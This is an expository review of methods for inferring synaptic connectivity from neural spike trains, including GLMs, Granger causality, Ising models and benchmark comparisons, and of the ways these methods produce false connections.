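Spike trains are lists of events, and a linear regression on them can predict negative numbers of spikes. The generalized linear model (GLM) avoids this by predicting the logarithm of the firing rate. One common form is

ln λ_i(t) = b_i + Σ_k h_i(k) n_i(t−k) + Σ_j Σ_k w_ij(k) n_j(t−k) + external_i(t)

Here n_j(t) is 1 if neuron j fires in time bin t and 0 otherwise, and the sum over j runs over the other recorded neurons.

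- λ_i(t) is the firing rate of neuron i. Multiplied by the length of a short bin, it gives approximately the probability of a spike in that bin.
- b_i sets the baseline rate.
- h_i(k) is the effect of the neuron's own spike k bins ago. It is strongly negative at first, because a neuron cannot fire again immediately.
- w_ij(k) is the effect of a spike in neuron j on neuron i after k bins. These values form a coupling filter, which gives the time course of the influence as well as its sign.
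- The external term stands for measured outside influences, such as a stimulus.

Because the sum is the logarithm of the rate, each effect multiplies the rate. A coupling of 0.7 roughly doubles it, and one of −0.7 roughly halves it. The analyst chooses the parameters that maximize the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded spikes under the model.

A GLM can also generate artificial spikes, and Stevenson and Körding (2010), in *On the Similarity of Functional Connectivity between Neurons Estimated across Timescales*, used one to find out what pairwise Granger causality was measuring in monkey motor cortex. They first computed Granger causality from the real spikes at several levels of smoothing. The pattern of connectivity was surprisingly robust, as its agreement with the unsmoothed pattern fell by only about 10% when they removed fluctuations faster than 10 cycles per second.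 It fell by about 50% when they removed those faster than about 1 cycle per second.

They then fitted GLMs to groups of ten neurons, with couplings lasting at most about 100 milliseconds, and repeated the analysis on spikes from the models. In these spikes, the agreement had already dropped by about 50% at 5 cycles per second, so fast, synapse-like couplings could not explain the slow pattern in the real data. Stevenson and Körding suggest common input or interactions on several timescales instead. They also found that the Granger values in the two directions between a pair of neurons differed by less than 2% on average. One-way synapses should produce a much larger difference, while a slow drive common to both neurons would produce roughly equal values.

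### Granger causality for spike trains

Kim, Putrino and colleagues (2011), in *A Granger Causality Measure for Point Process Models*, combined the GLM with Granger's comparison. (A point process is a random series of events in time, such as spikes.) For each ordered pair of neurons, the procedure is:

1. Fit the GLM for the receiver with the past spikes of all the neurons.
2. Remove the sender's coupling filter and fit the model again.
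3. Take twice the drop in log-likelihood. If there is no connection and there is enough data, this number follows a chi-squared distribution, with as many degrees of freedom as there were parameters in the filter.
4. After testing all the pairs, set the significance threshold so that an expected 5% of the reported connections are false.
5. Label each significant connection excitatory or inhibitory by the average sign of its filter.

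Kim and colleagues tested this method on nine simulated neurons in three groups of three. Each neuron had a baseline rate of 18 spikes per second, inhibited itself, and received inhibition from one other neuron and excitation from one or two. The simulation ran for 100 seconds in 1-millisecond steps and produced between 2,176 and 2,911 spikes per neuron. The method recovered the entire wiring diagram, including whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory, and inferred no connections between neurons that influenced each other only indirectly.

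The result is good, but the problem was easy. The simulation used the same kind of equation as the estimator, the estimator had access to every neuron, and the connections were very strong. Within a group, an excitatory spike multiplied the target's firing rate by 2.7 in the first millisecond and by 7.4 in each of the next two. At the baseline rate, each incoming spike therefore added roughly a quarter of a spike to the target's output, whereas most neurons need many inputs to fire at all.

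Kim and colleagues also varied the number of connections from 8 to 64 and added random fluctuations to the baseline. False positives generally stayed near the intended level, except when the fluctuations were about as large as the signal.

Bin width matters here, as it does in linear regression. *Maximum likelihood estimation of spatially dependent interactions* describes a pairwise version of the method with 10-millisecond bins and a 100-millisecond history. If a synapse takes 2 milliseconds to act, about 80% of its immediate effects fall in the same bin as the spike that caused them, and a model that uses only earlier bins cannot link them to the sender. With bins this wide, the method is better suited to slower interactions than to single synapses.

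### What happens when the input changes over time?

Neurons in a real experiment rarely have a constant baseline firing rate. When a monkey reaches for food, many cells in its motor cortex fire faster and then slower in a fixed order. The activity of a cell that peaks early then helps predict the activity of one that peaks late, whether or not they are connected.

Casile, Faghih and Brown (2021), in *Robust point-process Granger causality analysis in presence of exogenous temporal modulations*, tested how a time-varying external drive affects the method of Kim and colleagues. They simulated networks of four neurons with six randomly placed connections and gave each neuron a drive that rose and fell once per trial, peaking at a different time for each neuron. Over 100 networks of 40 trials each, the original method found about 94% of the real connections but also reported 26% of the absent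 ones, although the significance threshold was 5%.

The errors arise because the baseline b_i is constant, which leaves only the coupling filters flexible enough to fit changes in firing rate. Casile and colleagues therefore divided each trial into time windows and gave each window its own baseline. This reduced the false positive rate to 3.2%, and the method still found about 94% of the connections.

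They then repeated the test with integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up their inputs as voltage and fire at a threshold. Input to these neurons does not multiply the firing rate, so the simulation no longer matched the estimator's equation. This makes the test more convincing than the nine-neuron one, though four neurons is a very small network. The false positive rate was 3.6% with the correction and 27.3% without it.

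The correction needs repeated trials in which the external drive has the same timing. When only the drive's strength varied from trial to trial, and all the neurons varied together, false positives rose again to 8.5%. Adding a baseline parameter for each trial lowered them to 3.5%. Very regular firing can also cause false positives, because two independent neurons can stay in step long enough to look connected.

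The base-rate problem remains in large, sparse networks. If 1% of pairs are connected, more than three-quarters of the reported connections would be false even at the corrected rates, so a large recording needs a much stricter threshold and more data.

### Equilibrium and kinetic Ising models

Ising models come from the physics of magnets. The snapshot model that Roudi discussed is the equilibrium version. If s_i is +1 when neuron i fires in a time bin and −1 when it does not, the probability of a firing pattern is

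P(s) ∝ exp(Σ_i h_i s_i + Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j)

The field h_i sets how readily neuron i fires, and J_ij is the symmetric coupling between neurons i and j.

The kinetic version uses each bin to predict the next one. Sakellariou, Roudi and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of coupling asymmetry on mean-field solutions*, study a model in which neuron i fires at step t+1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−2θ_i(t))), where θ_i(t) = h_i + Σ_j J_ij s_j(t)

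Now J_ij and J_ji can differ. The model is a close relative of the GLM with a memory of one time bin.

Sakellariou and colleagues compare three approximations for finding the couplings, and all of them have the form

J = A⁻¹ C(1) C(0)⁻¹

This is the lagged-regression estimator with one correction, a diagonal matrix A that contains a gain for each receiving neuron. Without the correction, lagged regression on such a network returns approximately AJ, the effective coupling. In the simplest approximation, the gain is 1 − m_i², where m_i is the average of s_i. A neuron that fires in half of the bins has a gain of 1, and one that fires in 2% of them has a gain of about 0.08, so the same coupling would look almost 13 times weaker onto the quieter neuron.

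The approximations work best when couplings are weak. In simulations of 100 units over 100,000 steps, strong couplings and strong external fields made the errors larger.

| Method | What it assumes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Lagged regression | Linear dynamics, noise independent over time | A signed weight for each ordered pair |
| Granger causality | Usually a linear model with stable statistics | A non-negative number for each ordered pair |
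| Transfer entropy | Stable statistics and enough data to estimate probabilities, but no particular equation | Bits or nats for each ordered pair |
| Spike GLM | The log firing rate is a weighted sum of past spikes and known inputs | A signed filter over time for each ordered pair |
| Point-process Granger causality | The same as the GLM | A significance test for each ordered pair, with a sign |
| Equilibrium Ising model | Time bins are independent snapshots | A signed coupling for each pair, without direction |
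| Kinetic Ising model | Each bin depends only on the one before | A signed coupling for each ordered pair |

All of them can go wrong when unrecorded neurons drive the recorded ones.

### The dispute over Granger causality in neuroscience

In *A study of problems encountered in Granger causality analysis*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Stokes and Purdon (2017) argued that statistical and conceptual problems make Granger causality hard to apply and interpret in neuroscience. They examined John Geweke's version, which can split the influence of one signal on another by frequency and is popular for studying brain rhythms.

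Their first objection was that the traditional way of computing Granger causality gives biased or very noisy estimates. It fits one model with the sender and another without it. Even if activity in the full network depends on only the previous three time steps, the remaining signals carry traces of the removed one at longer delays, so an exact model of them generally needs infinitely many past time steps. A reduced model that uses few steps is therefore biased, while one that uses many has so many coefficients that the estimate becomes very noisy. In his 2015 doctoral thesis, *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data*, Stokes had already shown that separate fits can produce negative causality values at some frequencies, which would mean that extra information made the prediction worse.

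Faes, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, reran the critics' simulation, in which signal 1 drives signal 2 and signal 2 drives signal 3. When they fitted the full and reduced models separately, they also found strong bias with a memory of 3 steps and very large variability with 20. When they fitted only the full model and calculated the reduced model's error from it, the estimates closely followed the true values and were negligible where there was no connection. Barnett and colleagues got similar results from 10,000 simulated recordings of 500 time points, with no negative values.

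Stokes and Purdon accepted this in their response, *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*. They wrote that a single model fit avoids the problem and that they regretted having missed earlier papers on the solution, but that many analysts still used separate fits. The objection therefore applies to Granger causality computed with separate fits, and to published results that relied on them, but not to the measure itself. A smaller bias remains even with a single fit, because the estimate cannot be negative and so tends to be above zero when the true value is zero. Barnett and colleagues recommend correcting for this with surrogate data, which are artificial recordings without the connection.

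The second objection was that Granger causality does not depend on the receiver's dynamics. This is easy to check by hand. Let the receiver keep a fraction a of its own activity at each step:

x_2(t+1) = a x_2(t) + 0.5 x_1(t) + ξ_2(t+1)

The sender is again white noise, and all noise variances are 1. The receiver's own past accounts for the first term in both predictions, so the error variances are 1.25 and 1 for any value of a, and F is always 0.22. But raising a from 0 to 0.9 makes the effect of an input last for many steps instead of one, and raises the receiver's variance from 1.25 to about 6.6. F depends on how large the input is relative to the receiver's noise, not on how a shapes their later effects.

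No one disputed the mathematics, and Faes and colleagues confirmed that Granger causality stayed the same whether the receiver oscillated at 10, 30 or 50 cycles per second. They considered this reasonable because a closely related measure gives the share of the receiver's power at each frequency that comes from the sender. Multiplying that share by the receiver's power spectrum shows how much of its activity the sender explains. Barnett and colleagues argued that the critics wanted a description of the physical mechanism, whereas Granger causality measures directed information flow, a form of functional connectivity. Stokes and Purdon replied that researchers who have to interpret their data will tend to read information flow as mechanism anyway.

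The receiver's dynamics do not affect whether F is zero, so this objection does not undermine Granger causality as a test for whether a connection exists. It is a good reason not to read F as the strength of a synapse, which the defenders' own definition also rules out. *On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate* tested the method on simulated brain regions with known connections and likewise found that the relationship between Granger causality and the model's parameters is "frequently broken".

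The two sides also agreed that nonlinear dynamics, statistics that change over time and influences from outside the recording remain unsolved problems. Barnett and colleagues added measurement noise and sampling rates. A single fit of the full model does not correct for outside influences. In simulations by Casile and colleagues, these influences were enough to raise the false positive rate to five times its nominal level.

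## How accurate are the estimators on simulated networks?

Tests on four or nine neurons don't show how well the estimators work in a larger circuit, where each neuron has many inputs, most of which have little effect on their own. Five benchmarks give some idea. Zaytsev, Morrison and Deger (2015), in *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons*, fitted a spike GLM to a whole network. Kobayashi, Kurita and colleagues (2019), in *Reconstructing neuronal circuitry from parallel spike trains*, introduced GLMCC, which examines one pair of neurons at a time. Endo and colleagues compared GLMCC with CoNNECT. Chambers, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble stacking mitigates biases in inference of synaptic connectivity*, and Donner and colleagues each combined several estimators into one.

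| Benchmark | Simulated network | Data for the estimator | Connected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaytsev and colleagues | 1,000 GLM or integrate-and-fire neurons | All neurons, 1 hour | 20% |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | 1,000 Hodgkin–Huxley neurons | Samples of up to 100 neurons, 90 minutes | 15% |
| Endo and colleagues | 1,000 adaptive-threshold or Hodgkin–Huxley neurons | Samples of 50 neurons, up to 2 hours | 15% |
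| Chambers and colleagues | 1,200 integrate-and-fire neurons | Whole network, 2.5 minutes in short trials | 20% among excitatory neurons |
| Donner and colleagues | 300 integrate-and-fire neurons | Groups of 100 neurons, 1 hour | 5% |

Hodgkin–Huxley neurons simulate the ion currents that produce a spike. Adaptive-threshold neurons become harder to excite each time they fire.

### A fully recorded network of 1,000 neurons

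Zaytsev and colleagues began with the easiest case, a network of neurons that followed the estimator's equation. Four-fifths of the neurons were excitatory. Each excitatory synapse raised the receiving cell's voltage by 1 millivolt (mV), each inhibitory synapse lowered it by 5 mV, and the neurons fired about four times per second. The estimator received every spike, the true synaptic delay and the true membrane time constant, which sets how long the effect of an input lasts. It returned a million weights, which Zaytsev and colleagues sorted into excitatory, inhibitory and absent connections. They misclassified 0.73% of the pairs.

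In a second simulation, they used integrate-and-fire neurons and withheld the delay and the time constant. They then chose the values that best predicted spikes not used in the fit. This gave a time constant of 10 milliseconds instead of the true 20, but the error rate was only 0.70%. The model mismatch therefore had almost no effect on deciding which pairs were connected, although the inferred strengths could no longer be compared with the true ones in millivolts.

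Variation between neurons did much more harm. When synaptic strengths varied by up to 20% and delays ranged from 1 to 2 milliseconds, the estimator still assumed one delay and one time constant for the whole network, and the error rate rose to 5.99%. Adding a penalty for non-zero weights reduced it to 3.64%. Recall and precision follow from the published error counts:

| Simulated network | Pairs misclassified | Recall | Precision |
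|---|---|---|---|
| GLM neurons | 0.73% | 99% | 98% |
| Identical integrate-and-fire neurons | 0.70% | 99% | 98% |
| Varied integrate-and-fire neurons | 5.99% | 95% | 79% |
| The same, with a penalty | 3.64% | 85% | 97% |

The penalty removed most of the false connections but tripled the missed ones, from about 9,600 to about 31,000. The overall error rate does not show this tradeoff, and it would be 20% even if the estimator reported no connections.

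Zaytsev and colleagues also linked ten groups of 50 neurons into a chain in one of their networks, with the excitatory neurons of each group exciting the whole of the next group. They then recorded two hours of activity from every neuron, during which the chain never fired in sequence. Clustering the inferred weights revealed the groups. When they stimulated the first group in a simulation built from those weights, activity ran down the chain as it did in the original network, so the fitted model could predict behavior that was absent from the data.

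In *Inference of synaptic connectivity and external variability in neural microcircuits*, Baker, Froudarakis and colleagues (2020) say that GLMs had relatively low accuracy in tests on integrate-and-fire networks, including this one. That is hard to reconcile with the results for identical neurons. Their stronger criticism is that each simulated neuron received its own independent input from outside the network, whereas neighboring neurons in a living brain probably receive correlated input. They also found that the inverse covariance matrix, although it does not determine the wiring uniquely, is often closely related to it in practice, and that inference improves when the analyst knows which neurons are excitatory and which are inhibitory.

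### Methods that examine one pair at a time

Fitting a GLM to 1,000 neurons took a supercomputer in 2015, with about 100,000 threads running for roughly half an hour. Pairwise methods are much cheaper. GLMCC fits a curve to the cross-correlogram of two neurons:

c(t) = exp[a(t) + J_12 f(t) + J_21 f(−t)]

Here t is the time from a spike of one neuron to a spike of the other. The slowly changing term a(t) fits broad humps. The function f(t) is zero until the synaptic delay has passed, then jumps up and decays within a few milliseconds. J_12 and J_21 are the inferred couplings in the two directions. Because the method uses only two spike trains, it can't attribute a peak to a third neuron, even if that neuron was recorded.

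Kobayashi and colleagues found that the errors depended strongly on the significance level. In a sample of 20 neurons with 32 real connections, a level of 0.01 produced 15 false connections. Lowering it to 10⁻²⁴ removed all of them but missed 22 real ones. They chose 0.001, which gave the highest Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). On the simulated data, the classical cross-correlogram test gave 88 false connections, the jitter test 27 and GLMCC 13. The jitter test also missed many real connections, especially inhibitory ones, probably because it tests each narrow time bin separately, while inhibition lowers the firing rate slightly over several bins.

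CoNNECT learns to recognize synapses from examples instead of using an equation. It takes the 100 spike counts of a correlogram from −50 to 50 milliseconds, predicts whether a connection exists, and estimates its strength. Endo and colleagues trained it on about 80,000 simulated pairs, then tested it and four other methods on eight new samples of 50 neurons. The classical test again produced many false positives, while the jitter test and an extended GLM missed many connections. CoNNECT and GLMCC had the best MCCs. Of the two, GLMCC missed somewhat more connections, and CoNNECT reported more false ones.

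Lengthening the recording from 10 minutes to 2 hours reduced the number of connections CoNNECT missed but barely changed the number of false ones. Because random error should shrink with more data, many of the false connections must have had a systematic cause. Endo and colleagues show unconnected pairs whose correlograms have a sharp peak, presumably from an indirect path through other neurons. The classical test, GLMCC and CoNNECT all wrongly classified these pairs as connected, so agreement between these methods is weak evidence that a connection is real. Kobayashi and colleagues likewise found more false connections than their significance level allowed for, and suspected that paths through unrecorded neurons were the cause.

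### Combining estimators

If different estimators make different mistakes, combining them should help. Chambers and colleagues tried combining seven simple measures, including lagged correlation, mutual information and transfer entropy. They scored each measure by how many connections it could report while keeping 80% of them correct.

Correcting the measures mattered more than choosing between them. Transfer entropy, for example, gives a high score to any strong dependence, so pairs that fired together less often than chance ranked alongside excitatory connections. Removing these pairs raised the number of reported connections in one network from 176 to 1,611. Some neurons also had high scores with almost every other neuron, and correcting for each neuron's average score raised the number to 2,986. After similar corrections and one for unequal variability, counting how often one neuron fired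 one time bin after another neuron did as well as transfer entropy, with 3,117 connections against 3,048.

A weighted sum of all seven measures found roughly 1,000 more pairs than the best single measure, but still only a small share of the roughly 200,000 connections between excitatory neurons in these networks. Most neurons fired only a few hundred spikes in the 2.5 minutes of activity, which was not enough data to find more at this precision.

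Donner and colleagues gave the outputs of six estimators to a small neural network, which classified each pair of neurons as excitatory, inhibitory or unconnected. They tested it on simulated networks with about 0.2, 0.4 and 1 burst per second. Random guessing would score 0.05 on their main measure, the area under the precision-recall curve.

Transfer entropy scored 0.74 with the fewest bursts and 0.55 with the most, when it inferred many false connections. GLMCC, by contrast, scored lowest at the intermediate rate (0.65) and higher with the fewest bursts (0.76) and the most (0.79). The combined estimator did better than all six of its inputs under every condition. Its gain was largest at the intermediate rate, where it scored 0.88, mainly because it inferred fewer false excitatory connections and found more of the inhibitory connections. It also needed less data, although its accuracy still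 declined in recordings shorter than an hour.

### Calcium signals and brain scans

All of these benchmarks used exact spike times, but the first Connectomics Challenge, a public competition held in 2014, used simulated calcium imaging of networks of 1,000 neurons. Calcium signals fade much more slowly than spikes, which makes it harder to tell the order in which neurons fire. Sutera, Joly and colleagues won with the method they describe in *Simple connectome inference from partial correlation statistics in calcium imaging* (2014). They filtered the signals to bring out the spikes and then computed partial correlations, reaching an area under the ROC curve of about 0.94. As the base-rate example showed, a method can score this high and still have low precision in a sparse network.

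Timing is even less useful in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. The delay differs between brain regions, so one region's signal can lead another's even when the influence runs the other way. *Network modelling methods for FMRI* (Smith, Miller and colleagues, 2011) compared many estimators on simulated scans of 5 to 50 regions. Partial correlation was among the best at finding which regions were connected, while methods based on time lags, including Granger causality, did very badly.

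In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) computed Granger causality between parts of a simulated computer chip while it ran video games. Only some of the influences they inferred matched the chip's known design.

### Why a high score may not carry over

Both Kobayashi and colleagues and Endo and colleagues did not count weak excitatory synapses as connections. The cutoff was 1 mV for Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and 0.1 mV for adaptive-threshold neurons. In the adaptive-threshold network, each neuron had 100 excitatory and 50 inhibitory inputs, about 15% of the possible connections. The cutoff reduced this to about 10% by excluding roughly half of the excitatory synapses. An estimator that found 80% of the remaining connections and none of the weak ones would have a recall of 80% by this scoring, but only about 53% against the full wiring. Endo and colleagues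 report that changing the cutoff did not affect how the methods compared with each other, so it is reasonable for ranking them, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how much of a circuit they can recover.

Chambers and colleagues left out connections for a different reason. They counted a synapse only if the receiving neuron fired at least once in the same time bin as the sender or in the next one, because a synapse that never had a chance to contribute to a spike can't be inferred from spikes. This kept between 35% and 72% of the true connections, depending on the network and the bin width.

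The case for ignoring weak synapses comes from the amount of data they need. For GLMCC, Kobayashi and colleagues derived the minimum recording time

T > c² / (τ λ_pre λ_post a² w²)

where λ_pre and λ_post are the two firing rates, w is the size of the synapse's effect in millivolts, τ is how long the effect lasts, c depends on the significance level, and a converts millivolts into the coupling that the method estimates. Halving the strength of a synapse quadruples the time, and so does halving both firing rates. With τ set to 1 millisecond, the value they chose for recordings from rat hippocampus, excitatory connections need at least this long:

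| Spikes per second in each neuron | 5 mV | 1 mV | 0.5 mV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| 1 | 3 hours | 50 hours | 200 hours |

Most excitatory synapses in these simulations are weak and most excitatory neurons fire slowly, so long recordings are necessary. A map inferred from a short recording will contain too few connections between excitatory neurons, even if the estimator makes no other mistakes.

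The same formula implies that detecting an inhibitory synapse takes only about a sixteenth of the recording time needed for an excitatory synapse with an equal effect in millivolts, because Kobayashi and colleagues gave inhibitory synapses a longer-lasting effect. Zaytsev and colleagues made almost no errors on inhibitory connections between identical neurons, but those synapses were five times as strong as the excitatory ones. In the simulations of Donner and colleagues, GLMCC was less reliable for inhibitory connections than for excitatory ones. How easily inhibitory connections can be detected seems to depend largely on the simulation's settings, so it would be unwise to assume they are either easy or hard to detect in a living circuit.

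Tuning an estimator on simulations similar to the test networks also raises its scores. Kobayashi and colleagues chose the significance level and the factor a on simulated data from the kind of network they tested. As noted earlier, CoNNECT and GLMCC each did better on the simulator used to develop it, which suggests that this advantage is large enough to change which method scores higher. Donner and colleagues also trained their combined estimator on integrate-and-fire simulations similar to the test networks. The MCCs they report for simulated data use the threshold that maximized the MCC, and finding that threshold requires knowing the wiring.

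Precision also depends on how densely the network is connected. In Zaytsev and colleagues' easiest case, the estimator wrongly flagged about 0.6% of the unconnected pairs. If it had the same recall and false positive rate in a network with only 1% of pairs connected, its precision would fall from 98% to about 64%. With varied neurons and no penalty, precision would fall from 79% to about 13%. An estimator might behave somewhat differently in a sparser network, but its precision would clearly be lower.

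In Endo and colleagues' recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex, CoNNECT inferred 195 connections among 45,582 ordered pairs, or about 0.4%. A false positive rate of 0.2% would produce about 90 false connections, nearly half of the number inferred. Even a very good score in simulations with 10% visible connectivity can't rule out a false positive rate that low.

The activity in the easiest simulations was also only weakly correlated. Zaytsev and colleagues chose a network of integrate-and-fire neurons that fired irregularly and without synchrony, and gave the neurons independent outside input. Endo and colleagues made their test harder by adding slow oscillations to three groups of 100 neurons, which caused errors in the classical cross-correlogram test. They still found the correlograms from monkey cortex more complicated than the simulated ones.

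### Two checks on living circuits

The crab circuit that Gerhard and colleagues studied has three types of neuron, PD, LP and PY, which fire bursts in that order and then repeat. Each type inhibits the other two, except that PY has no connection to PD. Kispersky and colleagues had earlier applied linear Granger causality to the same recordings and found three strong influences, which followed the firing order: PD to LP, LP to PY, and PY to PD. The last of these connections doesn't exist, and the analysis missed three real ones.

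Gerhard and colleagues replaced the linear model with a GLM for spikes and measured each coupling by the net area under its filter instead of by its statistical significance. With the GLM, all six couplings were highly significant, including the one for the missing connection, so testing for significance would have implied a fully connected circuit. Only the GLM combined with the area measure ranked the missing connection last. About 30 seconds of data was enough for stable estimates.

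This is encouraging, but the rhythm may partly explain it. The three couplings that run against the firing order were estimated as strongly inhibitory because the receiving neurons never fired within the 0.1-second window of the filters. The three that follow the firing order were estimated as weak to moderate. The missing connection follows the firing order, so it might have ranked low even if it had existed. All four animals produced the same rhythm, so their matching rankings are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be.

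Donner and colleagues grew cultures of cortical neurons on a dense array of electrodes. They recorded spikes for about three hours, then attached a pipette to a single cell and measured the currents flowing into it while the array recorded its neighbors. A regression matched these currents to the neighbors' spikes. In three cells, they identified 26 connections among 131 candidate pairs. These reference connections are therefore also inferred, but from much more direct evidence than spike trains. In simulations, the regression was reliable for a wide range of settings but did worse with low firing rates and correlated spiking.

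| Estimator | Real connections found, out of 26 | Connections reported | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed cross-correlogram | 23 | 53 | 43% | 0.49 |
| GLMCC | 14 | 39 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Transfer entropy | 16 | 38 | 42% | 0.36 |
| Combined estimator | 17 | 26 | 65% | 0.56 |

The counts for GLMCC give an MCC of about 0.26, not the published 0.37, so one of these numbers may be a misprint. Either way, the scores on living cultures are well below those on simulated networks, where GLMCC had an MCC between 0.65 and 0.79 and the combined estimator reached 0.81 at the intermediate burst rate. The test on cultures should have been easier in two respects, because the recordings were three times as long and 20% of the candidate pairs were connected, compared with 5% in the simulations. At a density of 5%, the combined estimator's recall and false positive rate in the cultures would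 give a precision of only about 29%.

With 26 connections onto three cells, small differences between methods mean little. The combined estimator found one more real connection than transfer entropy, which could easily be chance. The methods differed more in how many false connections they reported. The combined estimator reported 9, transfer entropy reported 22, and the smoothed cross-correlogram, which found the most real connections, reported 30.

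## Why do strongly recurrent networks produce systematic errors?

Longer recordings removed few of CoNNECT's false connections, probably because a method that examines one pair of neurons at a time can't rule out indirect paths. An estimator that uses the activity of every neuron at once has the information to account for those paths. But Das and Fiete (2020) showed in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* that even with unlimited data, such an estimator can be biased toward inferring connections between unconnected neurons whose activity is highly correlated.

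### A ring with one adjustable strength

Das and Fiete arranged their simulated neurons in a ring. Every neuron had the same pattern of connections to the neurons around it, so each row of W was the row above it shifted by one place. They multiplied all the weights by a single parameter, r, so they could strengthen or weaken the recurrent connections without changing the wiring diagram.

The weights around each neuron follow a "Mexican hat" profile, which is the difference between a narrow bell curve and a slightly wider one. Yoon (2025), in *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses*, later used the same network and listed the parameters for its strongest regime. For two neurons d positions apart,

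W(d) = exp(−d²/2σ_1²) − a exp(−d²/2σ_2²)

with σ_1 = 6.98, σ_2 = 7.00 and a = 1.0005 on a ring of 100 neurons. The two curves almost cancel, which leaves small negative weights:

| Distance between neurons | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.0006 | −0.0015 | −0.0023 | −0.00006 | 0 |

With these parameters, a neuron inhibits its nearest neighbors weakly, neurons about 10 positions away most strongly, and neurons on the far side of the ring not at all. Other Mexican-hat profiles often have excitation in the middle and inhibition around it.

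The input to neuron i is

g_i(t) = r Σ_j W_ij s_j(t) + b(1 + noise_i(t))

Here s_j jumps by 1 whenever neuron j fires and then decays over about 10 milliseconds, and b is a constant drive that every neuron receives. Neuron i fires when g_i exceeds a threshold of 0.000735. The drive is 0.001, so a neuron keeps firing unless inhibition or noise holds it below the threshold. In the strongest regime, r is 0.025, and each recent spike from a neuron 10 positions away lowers the input by about 0.00006. Five such spikes are enough to cancel the 0.000265 by which the drive exceeds the threshold.

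### How unconnected neurons come to fire together

Suppose the neurons around position 0 are active. They silence the neurons around position 10, which then stop inhibiting the neurons beyond them. The neurons around position 25 therefore receive less inhibition than average and can fire, which silences the neurons on their far side. This continues around the ring until there are evenly spaced groups of active neurons, called bumps, with silent neurons in between.

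The eigenvalues of W give the spacing. On a ring like this, the characteristic patterns of activity are waves, and the eigenvalue of a wave with m cycles around the ring is Σ_d W(d) cos(2πmd/100). With the parameters above, it is largest for m = 4, so the recurrent connections favor a pattern of four bumps, 25 positions apart. Neurons at the same place in two adjacent bumps tend to fire together, although the weight between them is less than 3% of the strongest weight, and neurons in opposite bumps fire together without any connection between them.

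How strong these correlations become depends on r. For an illustration, take the linear network x = Wx + ξ from the section on correlation, use the ring's weights for W, and scale them up. The correlations then depend on the largest eigenvalue of the scaled matrix:

| Largest eigenvalue | Correlation 10 positions apart (connected) | Correlation 50 positions apart (unconnected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.11 | 0.01 |
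| 0.9 | −0.58 | 0.52 |
| 0.95 | −0.73 | 0.81 |

In the top row, the connected pair's correlation is about ten times the unconnected pair's, so a cutoff between the two would separate them. This is the weak-coupling case in which Lünsmann and colleagues proved that correlations can reveal the wiring. In the bottom row, the unconnected pair has the larger correlation. The last step, from 0.9 to 0.95, requires increasing the weights by only about 6%. The spiking network has a threshold and is not linear, so these numbers don't describe it exactly, but the same amplification occurs there.

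According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits*, Das and Fiete varied r to move their network through three regimes. With weak recurrent weights, the network resembles a sensory circuit, whose activity mostly reflects its input. With medium weights, it amplifies that input. With strong weights, it forms its own patterns and can sustain them, as a memory circuit must. Some models of the brain's sense of direction work this way, using the position of a bump of activity on the ring to represent the direction the animal's head points.

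### The false connections

In the strongly recurrent regime, estimators inferred connections between unconnected neurons. Medical Xpress reports that Das and Fiete found the same type of error with a wide range of inference methods. They changed only the strength of the weights, so differences in wiring cannot explain why the errors appeared in one regime and not another. Their 2019 preprint describes the error as a failure to fully explain away the correlations between unconnected neurons.

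Yoon measured this error in the strongest regime by simulating eight minutes of activity in 100 neurons, recording every spike, and fitting a GLM. The GLM's normalized weight error was 0.244. This is the square root of the weight error defined earlier, so 0 is perfect and an estimate of all zeros would score 1.

The GLM found the general shape of the profile around each neuron. It also inferred extra dips further away, which appear in the full weight matrix as stripes parallel to the diagonal. The spacing of the activity bumps, which repeat every 25 positions, suggests why. Neurons 10 positions away strongly inhibit the receiving neuron. Neurons 35 positions away have almost no effect on it, but they are active at nearly the same times as those 10 positions away. An estimator that doesn't describe the real inhibition exactly can improve its fit by assigning part of it to the more distant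 neurons.

### Why more data cannot fix a wrong model

If an estimator's model is correct, more data brings the inferred couplings closer to the true ones. Ghio and Saad (2026), in *Latent kinetic Ising models of neural spike trains*, showed this using spikes that their own model generated for a sparse network of 100 neurons. Lengthening the recording from 10,000 to 80,000 time steps raised the area under the ROC curve from about 0.79 to 0.99.

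If the model is wrong, more data brings the inferred couplings closer to the values that make the model fit best, which may differ from the true weights. For maximum-likelihood methods such as the GLM, the best-fitting values bring the model's predicted distribution of spikes as close as possible to the real one.

An illustration with three neurons shows how strong correlation makes this worse. Neuron x_1 drives neuron y with a weight of 1, and neuron x_2 has no connection to y. Both x_1 and x_2 have variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. The only mismatch is that the recording of x_1 contains independent measurement noise of variance 0.1, while the estimator, a linear regression of y on the two recorded signals, assumes that it contains none. With unlimited data, the regression returns

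coupling from x_1 = (1 − ρ²) / (1.1 − ρ²)

coupling from x_2 = 0.1ρ / (1.1 − ρ²)

| Correlation between x_1 and x_2 | Inferred coupling from x_1 (true value 1) | Inferred coupling from x_2 (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Every row has the same amount of measurement noise. At a correlation of 0.2, the false coupling is so small that any reasonable threshold would remove it. At 0.95, it is almost as large as the real one, and at 0.99 it is about five times as large.

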